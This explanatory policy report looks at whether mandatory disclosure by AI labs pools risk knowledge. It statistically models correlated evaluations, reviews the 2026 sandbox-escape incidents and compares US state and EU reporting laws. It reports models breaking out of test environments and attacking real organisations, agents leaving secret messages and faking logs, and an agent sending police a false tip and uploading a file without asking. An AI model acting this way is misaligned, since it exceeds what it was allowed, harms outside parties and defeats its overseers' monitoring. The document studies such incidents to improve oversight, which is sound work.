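# Whether Mandatory Disclosure by AI Developers Would Pool Knowledge of AI Risk

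## What it means to pool knowledge about AI risk

Pooling knowledge about AI risk means combining what several AI developers know about the dangers of their models, so that at least one party can draw on all of it. A developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each lab learns things about its own models that rivals, regulators and investors do not know. Some US states and the European Union now require labs to disclose part of this knowledge, but these laws may not pool it. A lab can comply by filing a document that nobody compares with other labs' filings, and a published test result may not include enough detail for a rival to repeat the test.

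Knowledge of AI risk is scattered because each lab has full access only to its own test results, its records of what its models did for customers and staff, and its plans for what to train next. The public never sees some of this activity. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that labs increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

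Governments largely depend on what AI developers tell them. At a meeting of national leaders in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that current knowledge about the safety of AI models comes from their developers, even though businesses and governments also use the models, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong added that users also encounter serious failures and near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A bank that encounters one has little way of knowing whether other banks have had the same problem.

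### What the labs know

Disclosure rules for AI can cover three kinds of information: evaluation results, incidents and capability forecasts. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and a lab usually runs it before releasing the model. For example, if a lab gives a new model 100 programs with known security holes and the model breaks into 40 of them, the evaluation result is 40 out of 100.

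An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits. For example, AI agents run by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, includes this case.

A capability forecast is a lab's own estimate of what its models will be able to do, and when. Before training starts, a lab may expect that the model it will finish in June can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists information a lab could share at that stage, including the expected capability level, whether the model will approach a risk threshold, the start and end dates of training, and the computing power the lab expects to use. Outsiders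 could check these items against one another, because a model's performance tends to follow from the computing power and data used to train it. For example, they could question a lab that predicted a modest model from a very large training run.

An evaluation result describes how a model behaves under test conditions, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. An incident report describes what a model did in use, but it usually comes only after the model has caused harm or alarm. A forecast gives others time to prepare, but it is the least certain of the three and the most useful to a competitor.

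### Who could use the knowledge, and how it reaches them

Rival labs can use the disclosed information most directly. A lab that learns how a competitor's model evaded monitoring can search its own logs for the same method. Regulators can compare labs and, where the law allows, order changes. Investors decide how much money a lab gets and on what terms, so their assessment of the risk affects how much carelessness costs the lab.

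These audiences need different levels of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities go to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of how labs train their models, including current and upcoming training runs. Rivals would therefore learn about each other's failures but not each other's plans, and investors are not among the proposed recipients.

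The information can travel through three channels. The first is public disclosure, usually through a system card, a document that a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Public disclosure reaches everyone at once, including rivals, regulators and investors, so labs leave out whatever an attacker or a competitor could exploit. Belfield suggests splitting the content in such cases. A lab could state publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell only its home government which security level it has reached.

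Under confidential reporting, labs give information to a public authority that does not publish it in full. Charnock and colleagues cite the private periodic reports that labs must submit under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Only the regulator receives these reports, so rivals and investors learn only what it chooses to pass on, which may be nothing. The regulator can therefore pool knowledge from many labs without any lab learning from the others' reports.

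In voluntary sharing, labs agree to exchange information with each other. The main example comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its member firms signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", and to use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements at member firms but does not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge their size. Investors and labs outside the Forum are not part of the exchange, and a regulator learns something only if a lab decides to brief it.

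The largest labs are extending this kind of cooperation. OpenAI was working on safety issues with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The same three companies plan their own standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Belfield notes that sharing commercially sensitive information privately with selected competitors may raise competition-law concerns, whereas sharing it with the public or with governments should not.

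People disagree about whether reporting of near misses should be voluntary or mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing because it expects a broad legal duty to bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage candor. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, because current rules can leave out events that reveal important safety failures. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but some arithmetic supports its concern about trivial reports.

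### What pooling gains

Take a failure that shows up in each lab's records with probability 0.2, independently of the other labs. A lab that reads only its own records has a 20% chance of seeing it. The chance that five labs all miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one of them has it on file is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

Pooling raises each lab's chance of learning about the failure from 20% to about two in three, because all five labs learn of it whenever any one of them finds the evidence. Without pooling, at least one lab would hold the evidence just as often, but the labs that missed it would not find out.

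False alarms add up in the same way. If each lab's records also have a 5% chance of producing a false warning, five labs' records have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Whoever receives the pooled reports must be able to tell the real warnings from the false ones.

Pooling can also make an estimate more precise. Suppose five labs each estimate how often models of a certain kind deceive the people supervising them. If the labs' errors are independent, they partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. If the estimates are also equally noisy, the average has one fifth of the variance of a single estimate, which means it scatters less widely around the truth.

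### What limits the gain

Errors cancel only insofar as they differ. Let s² be the variance of each lab's estimate, n the number of labs, and r the correlation between any two labs' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is then

s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between AI models, gives a short derivation of the formula. The variance of a sum of n estimates consists of n individual variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. As more labs join, the second term shrinks but rs² stays the same.

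Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the same formula to panels of AI models that grade other models' answers. They also express it as an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Five labs at different levels of correlation look like this:

| Correlation r | Variance of the average | Number of independent labs it is worth | Most it could be worth with unlimited labs | Typical squared gap between a lab and the average |
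|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 s² | 5 | no limit | 0.8 s² |
| 0.25 | 0.4 s² | 2.5 | 4 | 0.6 s² |
| 0.5 | 0.6 s² | 1.7 | 2 | 0.4 s² |
| 0.75 | 0.8 s² | 1.25 | 1.3 | 0.2 s² |

At a correlation of 0.5, five labs provide less information than two independent ones, and even a hundred would provide no more than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on the information dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

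The chance of detecting a failure also falls. Suppose that half the time all five labs run the same test, and so catch or miss the failure together, and the other half they search independently. The correlation between any two labs is again 0.5, and the chance that at least one detects the failure drops from 67% to 44%. Other patterns with the same correlation would give different figures, so the correlation alone does not determine how often all five labs miss the failure.

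Shared tools raise r. If five labs use the same public test and it fails to provoke a dangerous behavior, all five underestimate the danger, and the average of their estimates is also too low. Shared testers have the same effect, because an outside firm that examines several labs' models uses the same methods on each and habitually leaves out the same tests.

AI models that grade tests are a shared tool of this kind, and their mistakes overlap even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice results, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so better graders may not be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older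 models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. By the formula, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. These studies measure the mistakes of models, not those of the labs' safety teams, so they do not give a value of r for risk assessments. They do suggest that the number of companies is a poor guide to independence, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explicitly warns of this for systems that combine several models.

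Correlated errors are also hard to detect from the labs' own results. In the table, as r rises from 0 to 0.5, the gap between the labs halves even though their average becomes three times as noisy. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share; finding it requires an outside reference point or further assumptions. An incident can sometimes supply that reference point. If five labs' tests indicated that a model would not do something, and it then does it in the real world, the tests were wrong. A year without incidents is much weaker evidence that the tests were right.

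### Five conditions

Pooling depends on five conditions. Someone must produce the knowledge, report it and send it to someone who can use it. The reports must be comparable, and someone must act on them. If each condition held for four findings in five, independently of the others, all five would hold for about one finding in three.

Labs cannot disclose logs they did not keep or the results of tests they never ran. A mandate could even leave them with less to disclose. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to reveal safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

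Incomplete reporting lowers the chance that pooling will reveal a failure. If each of the five labs reports only half of the failures it sees, the chance that any one lab reports a given failure falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance that at least one does falls from 67% to 41%. One reporting channel can also reduce what firms share through another. The Frontier Model Forum argues that firms would tell a sharing group less if taking part triggered a duty to report to a regulator.

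A report then has to reach a recipient that can use it. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs the security to protect sensitive material, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They doubt that one agency should receive everything, since a cybersecurity agency and a biosecurity agency can each understand reports that the other cannot.

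Comparability matters most when someone wants to combine figures. If one lab's model breaks into 40 of 100 programs and another's breaks into 25 of a different 100, with more time for each attempt, a reader can't tell which model is more dangerous. Incident counts need a common scale, though a warning about a single failure does not, because a rival needs only enough description to look for the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum notes that vague definitions lead each company to interpret the criteria differently, and Wong's proposed pilot would begin with an agreed set of incident categories.

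Pooling knowledge does not automatically lead to action. A regulator can receive a clear, comparable report but lack the staff to investigate it, and a rival developer can read a warning but leave its own model unchanged. GovAI concludes that current regimes do not reliably ensure that labs report incidents, independent investigators examine them, or the industry uses the lessons. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements in 2026, yet the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' announcements and the firms whose systems the agents had breached.

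## How one lab's incident report led others to search in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own evaluation records for similar cases and found three break-ins it had not known about. The episode is the most direct evidence so far that a lab can learn about its own models from a rival's disclosure.

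### Two announcements of the same intrusion

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company had detected an intrusion earlier that week, concluded that an AI agent had carried it out from start to finish, and told law enforcement. It did not know which model the agent ran on, but it considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. It assumed an outside attacker in both cases and did not suggest that a lab's own evaluation had gone wrong.

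On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data, according to the technical report OpenAI released in August. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's security team to investigate unusual activity in a cybersecurity evaluation, and at first the team saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20 the team found Hugging Face credentials among files connected with its models' activity and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own intrusion, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. Each company had evidence that the other lacked, and they compared it in less than a day.

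On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had little chance of keeping this secret, because the victim had already disclosed the incident and had a record of OpenAI's server name. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that a lab would report an incident no outsider had noticed.

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team observed models gaining disallowed internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how significant this was. Knowledge can fail to reach the right people within a company, even before the company considers sharing it with rivals.

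Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion showed that an AI agent could attack a company, which gave readers reason to check whether they had been attacked too. OpenAI's later announcement about the same intrusion showed that the agent could come from a lab's own evaluation, so other labs had reason to check whether their own evaluations had caused attacks. Anthropic dates its search to OpenAI's announcement.

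### What Anthropic learned from its rival

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 evaluation runs, each a single attempt by a Claude model at one task, in which the model could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. On July 27 it notified the three organizations and the testing firm whose evaluations were involved. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

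OpenAI's report gave Anthropic a reason to search and a specific problem to look for. Anthropic says it searched in particular for signs that Claude, like OpenAI's models, had reached the internet from an evaluation that should have been sealed off. A specific target helped because the affected runs were rare. The three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched.

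Routine checks could easily have missed them. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says that it monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. If it had reviewed a random 1% of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ = 6%.

A 10% sample would have raised the chance to 47%, but a reviewer would still have had to recognize the problem. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found the three incidents within about a day.

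OpenAI's short announcement on July 21 was enough to prompt Anthropic to search, though it would not have been enough to reconstruct the incident. The announcement contained preliminary findings, and Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share more. OpenAI released its full technical report on August 26, almost four weeks after Anthropic had published its own results.

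OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment, whereas Anthropic's had used an internet connection that was open by mistake. Anthropic searched for unexpected internet access. If it had searched only for the method OpenAI's models used, it would probably have missed all three incidents it found.

Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's report about a danger that its own incidents had not involved. Anthropic says it realized from the report that it should make its test environments harder to break out of, although its own models had not needed to break out. It then built simulations based partly on OpenAI's incident and thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. In those simulations, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating tended to break out and attack simulated outside systems. The publicly available models that Anthropic tested did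 not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI's incident thus became part of Anthropic's evaluations, which is a more lasting way to pool knowledge than a single search.

The evidence that OpenAI's disclosure caused the search is Anthropic's own account. The timing supports that account, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to credit a competitor. But the July 30 report also listed differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic, and the company later withdrew part of that comparison.

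### What Irregular could see

All the incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in evaluations run with Irregular, a firm that tests models for several leading labs. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during one of its evaluations, according to an August 4 post by OpenAI (2026). Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs.

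OpenAI thus benefited indirectly from its own disclosure. Its July 21 announcement of one incident prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular then reviewed its logs. OpenAI learned of another incident eight days after its announcement.

Unlike its clients, Irregular ran the same evaluations on different companies' models, so before July 27 it was in the best position to notice that several of them had attacked the same real website, but it did not. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of hacking that the models were supposed to do, so ordinary monitoring tools flagged legitimate activity as well. Anthropic later traced one case back to January 2026, so signs of the problem had existed for about six months before anyone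 recognized them.

For about two days after July 27, Irregular knew something that OpenAI did not. The public had to wait until August 4, when OpenAI disclosed its case. Irregular published its own account only after all the affected clients had commented, out of respect for what it called their "respective processes". Irregular had the widest view of the problem but was the last to describe it publicly. That is understandable for a firm whose clients are the labs, but outsiders had to piece the connection together from separate announcements.

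Accounts differ on whether Irregular knew the connection was open. Anthropic attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular says the internet access was unintentional. However, a source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*) that the environment had internet access to make the evaluations realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If the source is right, Irregular knew about the connection while its clients were telling their models they were offline. A single line in a shared test plan could have exposed the mismatch. The source is anonymous, though, while Anthropic has said on the record that neither company knew.

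### Why the August reports are not independent evidence

Meta reported a similar case on August 5, saying that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by its testing partner (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioning Meta's safeguards identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the partner as Irregular. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, credits The Information with the first report, so Meta may have been confirming a story that was already coming out. It is unclear whether Meta found the case by searching its own records or heard about it from Irregular.

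Irregular says that the labs' disclosures after July 30 concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and so are not independent discoveries. The scenario used a fictional company name that happened to match a real website, and some models attacked the website instead of the simulated target. OpenAI describes the same coincidence, and Axios noted that OpenAI's case closely resembled Anthropic's.

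Irregular has an interest in keeping the count low, and its explanation does not cover everything. Each of Anthropic's three July incidents involved a different scenario, and only one involved the matching name. But the explanation is persuasive for the OpenAI and Meta cases. Together with Anthropic's matching case, they amount to roughly one observation about how often evaluation environments fail. They provide somewhat more evidence about how models behave when an environment fails, because models from three labs made similar mistakes. Irregular urges caution even about this evidence, since the website had weak security and most leading models could have broken into it.

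The other report of August 4 came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

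This case began differently from Irregular's, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and traced them to the evaluation. OpenAI's announcement a week earlier had not prompted the discovery. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, the day before both organizations published.

The July and early August announcements therefore come down to three testing environments:

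| Where the evaluation ran | Labs with models involved | Who found the problem, and how | Dates of public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI, through security monitoring | July 16 and 21 |
| Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Anthropic, by searching its records after OpenAI's announcement | July 30, August 4 and 5 |
| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI, through security monitoring | August 4 |

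Only the Irregular cases came to light because of another lab's disclosure. Hugging Face, OpenAI and AISI would have found the others anyway.

AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent and were not separate incidents. By its figures, about one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent trials.

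AISI's report did make it easier to compare the two companies, because it named both and gave the number of runs for each. OpenAI's post on the same evaluation referred only to "another lab". An outside tester that works with several labs can publish a comparison that no single lab is likely to publish about its rivals.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, also in one of Irregular's evaluations. Anthropic had missed it in July because its search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It found these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents.

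Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. The new search covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as records from training. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or greater severity. The fourth had come to light before this search began, because Anthropic was preparing its records for an outside investigator.

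The September assessment also corrected Anthropic's July explanation. The company had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend. It had argued that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

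Any lab that acted on the July report would have known to check for open internet connections, but would have had less reason to examine how its models handled signs that a target was real. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The July report was useful for starting searches but unreliable about the cause, so other labs also needed the September correction.

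A week later, on September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that the cases came from training or evaluation over the previous months. In one, an AI agent uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user, so that it would have a source to cite. OpenAI also announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases.

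On September 9, Anthropic had announced its own plan to report regularly on model behavior. Both companies were under public pressure after the summer's incidents, and both may have been planning these changes for some time, so the similar timing does not show that one copied the other.

### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic published another set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behavior, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on paid data. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It considered the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so rival labs could learn which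 behaviors to look for but received fewer details about each case.

More details of one case became public because the affected police department spoke about it. On July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no one had forwarded it to investigators.

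The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The notification came 81 days after the tip. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

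The false tip came five days before Anthropic began its July review, but the review covered only cybersecurity evaluations, the kind OpenAI's report had drawn attention to. The false tip happened in a different kind of evaluation. A rival's disclosure can help a lab find problems that both labs have, but the lab may still miss others.

### Labs that did not report a search

Anthropic is the only lab known to have started a search because of OpenAI's announcement, although it urged others to do the same in its July 30 report. Meta said that it was investigating and promised a "full retrospective". None of the disclosures described here came from the Frontier Model Forum's other three members, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies may still have searched and found nothing, shared their results privately, or found something and kept it to themselves.

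Outsiders cannot tell these possibilities apart, so a search that found nothing would still be worth reporting. If another lab searched 50,000 similar runs, it would expect about two affected runs at the rate Anthropic found in July, and it would have only a 12% chance of finding none if the runs were independent. Finding none would suggest that the lab's evaluation environments were better sealed or its models more careful, and rivals could ask what it had done differently. The evidence would be somewhat weaker than the 12% figure implies, because four of Anthropic's six affected runs hit the same target and so may not have been independent.

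The labs also chose to publish these accounts, whatever they had to tell regulators in private. Anthropic's July report is the best evidence that a lab will volunteer bad news, since the victims it contacted had not noticed the break-ins. But Anthropic published after OpenAI had faced the first criticism, and after telling the victims and Irregular, any of whom could have made the incidents public. A lab can stay silent much more easily about a problem it discovers entirely inside its own systems, with no victim, no outside tester and no earlier announcement by a rival.

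## What the laws require and who receives the reports

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain serious incidents to a government body. None of these laws requires that body to share the reports with other developers. Other developers can read only what the laws require each developer to publish, mainly a safety plan and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force during the summer of 2026, and state officials said it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

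### Which companies and incidents the laws cover

The three state laws follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state has amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

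Labs must report what the laws call critical safety incidents. The accounting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) gives three examples. One is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The third is a catastrophic risk that materializes.

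A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but KPMG and Davis Wright Tremaine both put it at 50 under the amended act.

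California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine a lab up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

The EU's AI Act sets lower thresholds than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure. A single death can count as a serious incident. Developers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

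| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; published safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
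| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Can the public request the reports? | No | KPMG lists no specific exemption | No | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| What rivals can read | Safety plans and transparency reports | Safety plans and transparency reports | Safety plans, transparency reports and redacted audits | Summaries of safety plans and model reports, where needed to manage risk |

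Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers of advanced models to operate in all three states. From 2027, a lab with a serious enough incident would therefore have to report it to each state separately, and usually to the EU as well. This duplication helps with pooling because each agency should receive reports from every large lab and can compare them without first persuading another government to share.

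### What happens to a report in California

A report under SB 53 can be very short. The law's section on incidents, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A lab must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. A lab that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

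A lab that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. If Anthropic's July incidents had been reportable, the company could have complied by filing its first explanation, without sending the state the correction it published in September.

The Office of Emergency Services must review every report a lab submits. Members of the public, including a victim such as Hugging Face, can also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports. The office or the attorney general may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Other AI developers are not on the list of recipients, and they cannot get the reports through a public records request because SB 53 exempts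 the reports from the California Public Records Act.

The same exemption covers what labs tell the state about models they use internally. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the office can learn about risks from models that no customer or rival has used. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page for people filing reports. Only staff who specifically need the information may see the summaries.

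Some information from the incident reports may reach rivals through an annual summary. The office must produce an anonymized and aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. SB 53 names only the Legislature and the governor as recipients, but KPMG describes the annual reports as public. According to KPMG, the first reports under the other two states' laws will come in 2028 and 2029.

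Even if every summary is public, many will arrive late. An incident that the office reviews in January 2027 might not appear until January 2028. Each summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which may include the details another lab would need to search its own records.

In the Hugging Face case, this route could have been slower than a public announcement. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on July 20 and announced it the next day. If the intrusion had qualified under SB 53, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, after Anthropic had searched its records and published the results. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, the day Anthropic began searching, but the report would still have gone only to the government.

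California may not keep receiving the reports. SB 53 lets the office designate a federal rule that is at least as strict on incident reporting, and labs can then follow that rule instead. The federal rule does not have to require labs to report to California, so if they switched to it, the state could lose the information it needs for its annual summary.

### What rivals can read

SB 53 also makes large developers publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says these frameworks must cover alignment with national and international standards, independent assessments, internal governance, protection of unreleased model weights and incident response. Developers must review them every year. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities,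 intended uses and restrictions, and on the results of catastrophic risk assessments.

A rival can learn from these documents how a lab says it would respond if a model escaped, and what the lab concluded about the model's dangers. If a model did escape, that fact would be in the incident report, which goes to the state, and not in these documents.

The published documents may also be hard to compare. An analysis for the California Assembly says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Two labs can comply while testing for different dangers and reporting at different levels of detail. But all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about risk or compliance, so a rival has some reason to trust what a lab writes.

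Illinois will give rivals more information by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Levi and colleagues say the audit must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Rivals could then learn where another company's safety procedures failed, even if no incident followed. The unredacted version is exempt from public records requests.

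### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below California's threshold

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026). A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

California's law covers events like the attack by OpenAI's agents, but it requires a report only after a disaster, so the main obstacle to requiring one was the scale of the harm. Under the law, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control can both be part of a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's agents did both. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. But there are no known deaths or injuries, and the known damage is far below $1 billion.

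Deception is a separate trigger for reporting, and whether it applied here is less clear. METR, which investigated the intrusion, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly and says it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab is the first to judge whether it does, and if the lab decides that it does not, the state may never receive a report.

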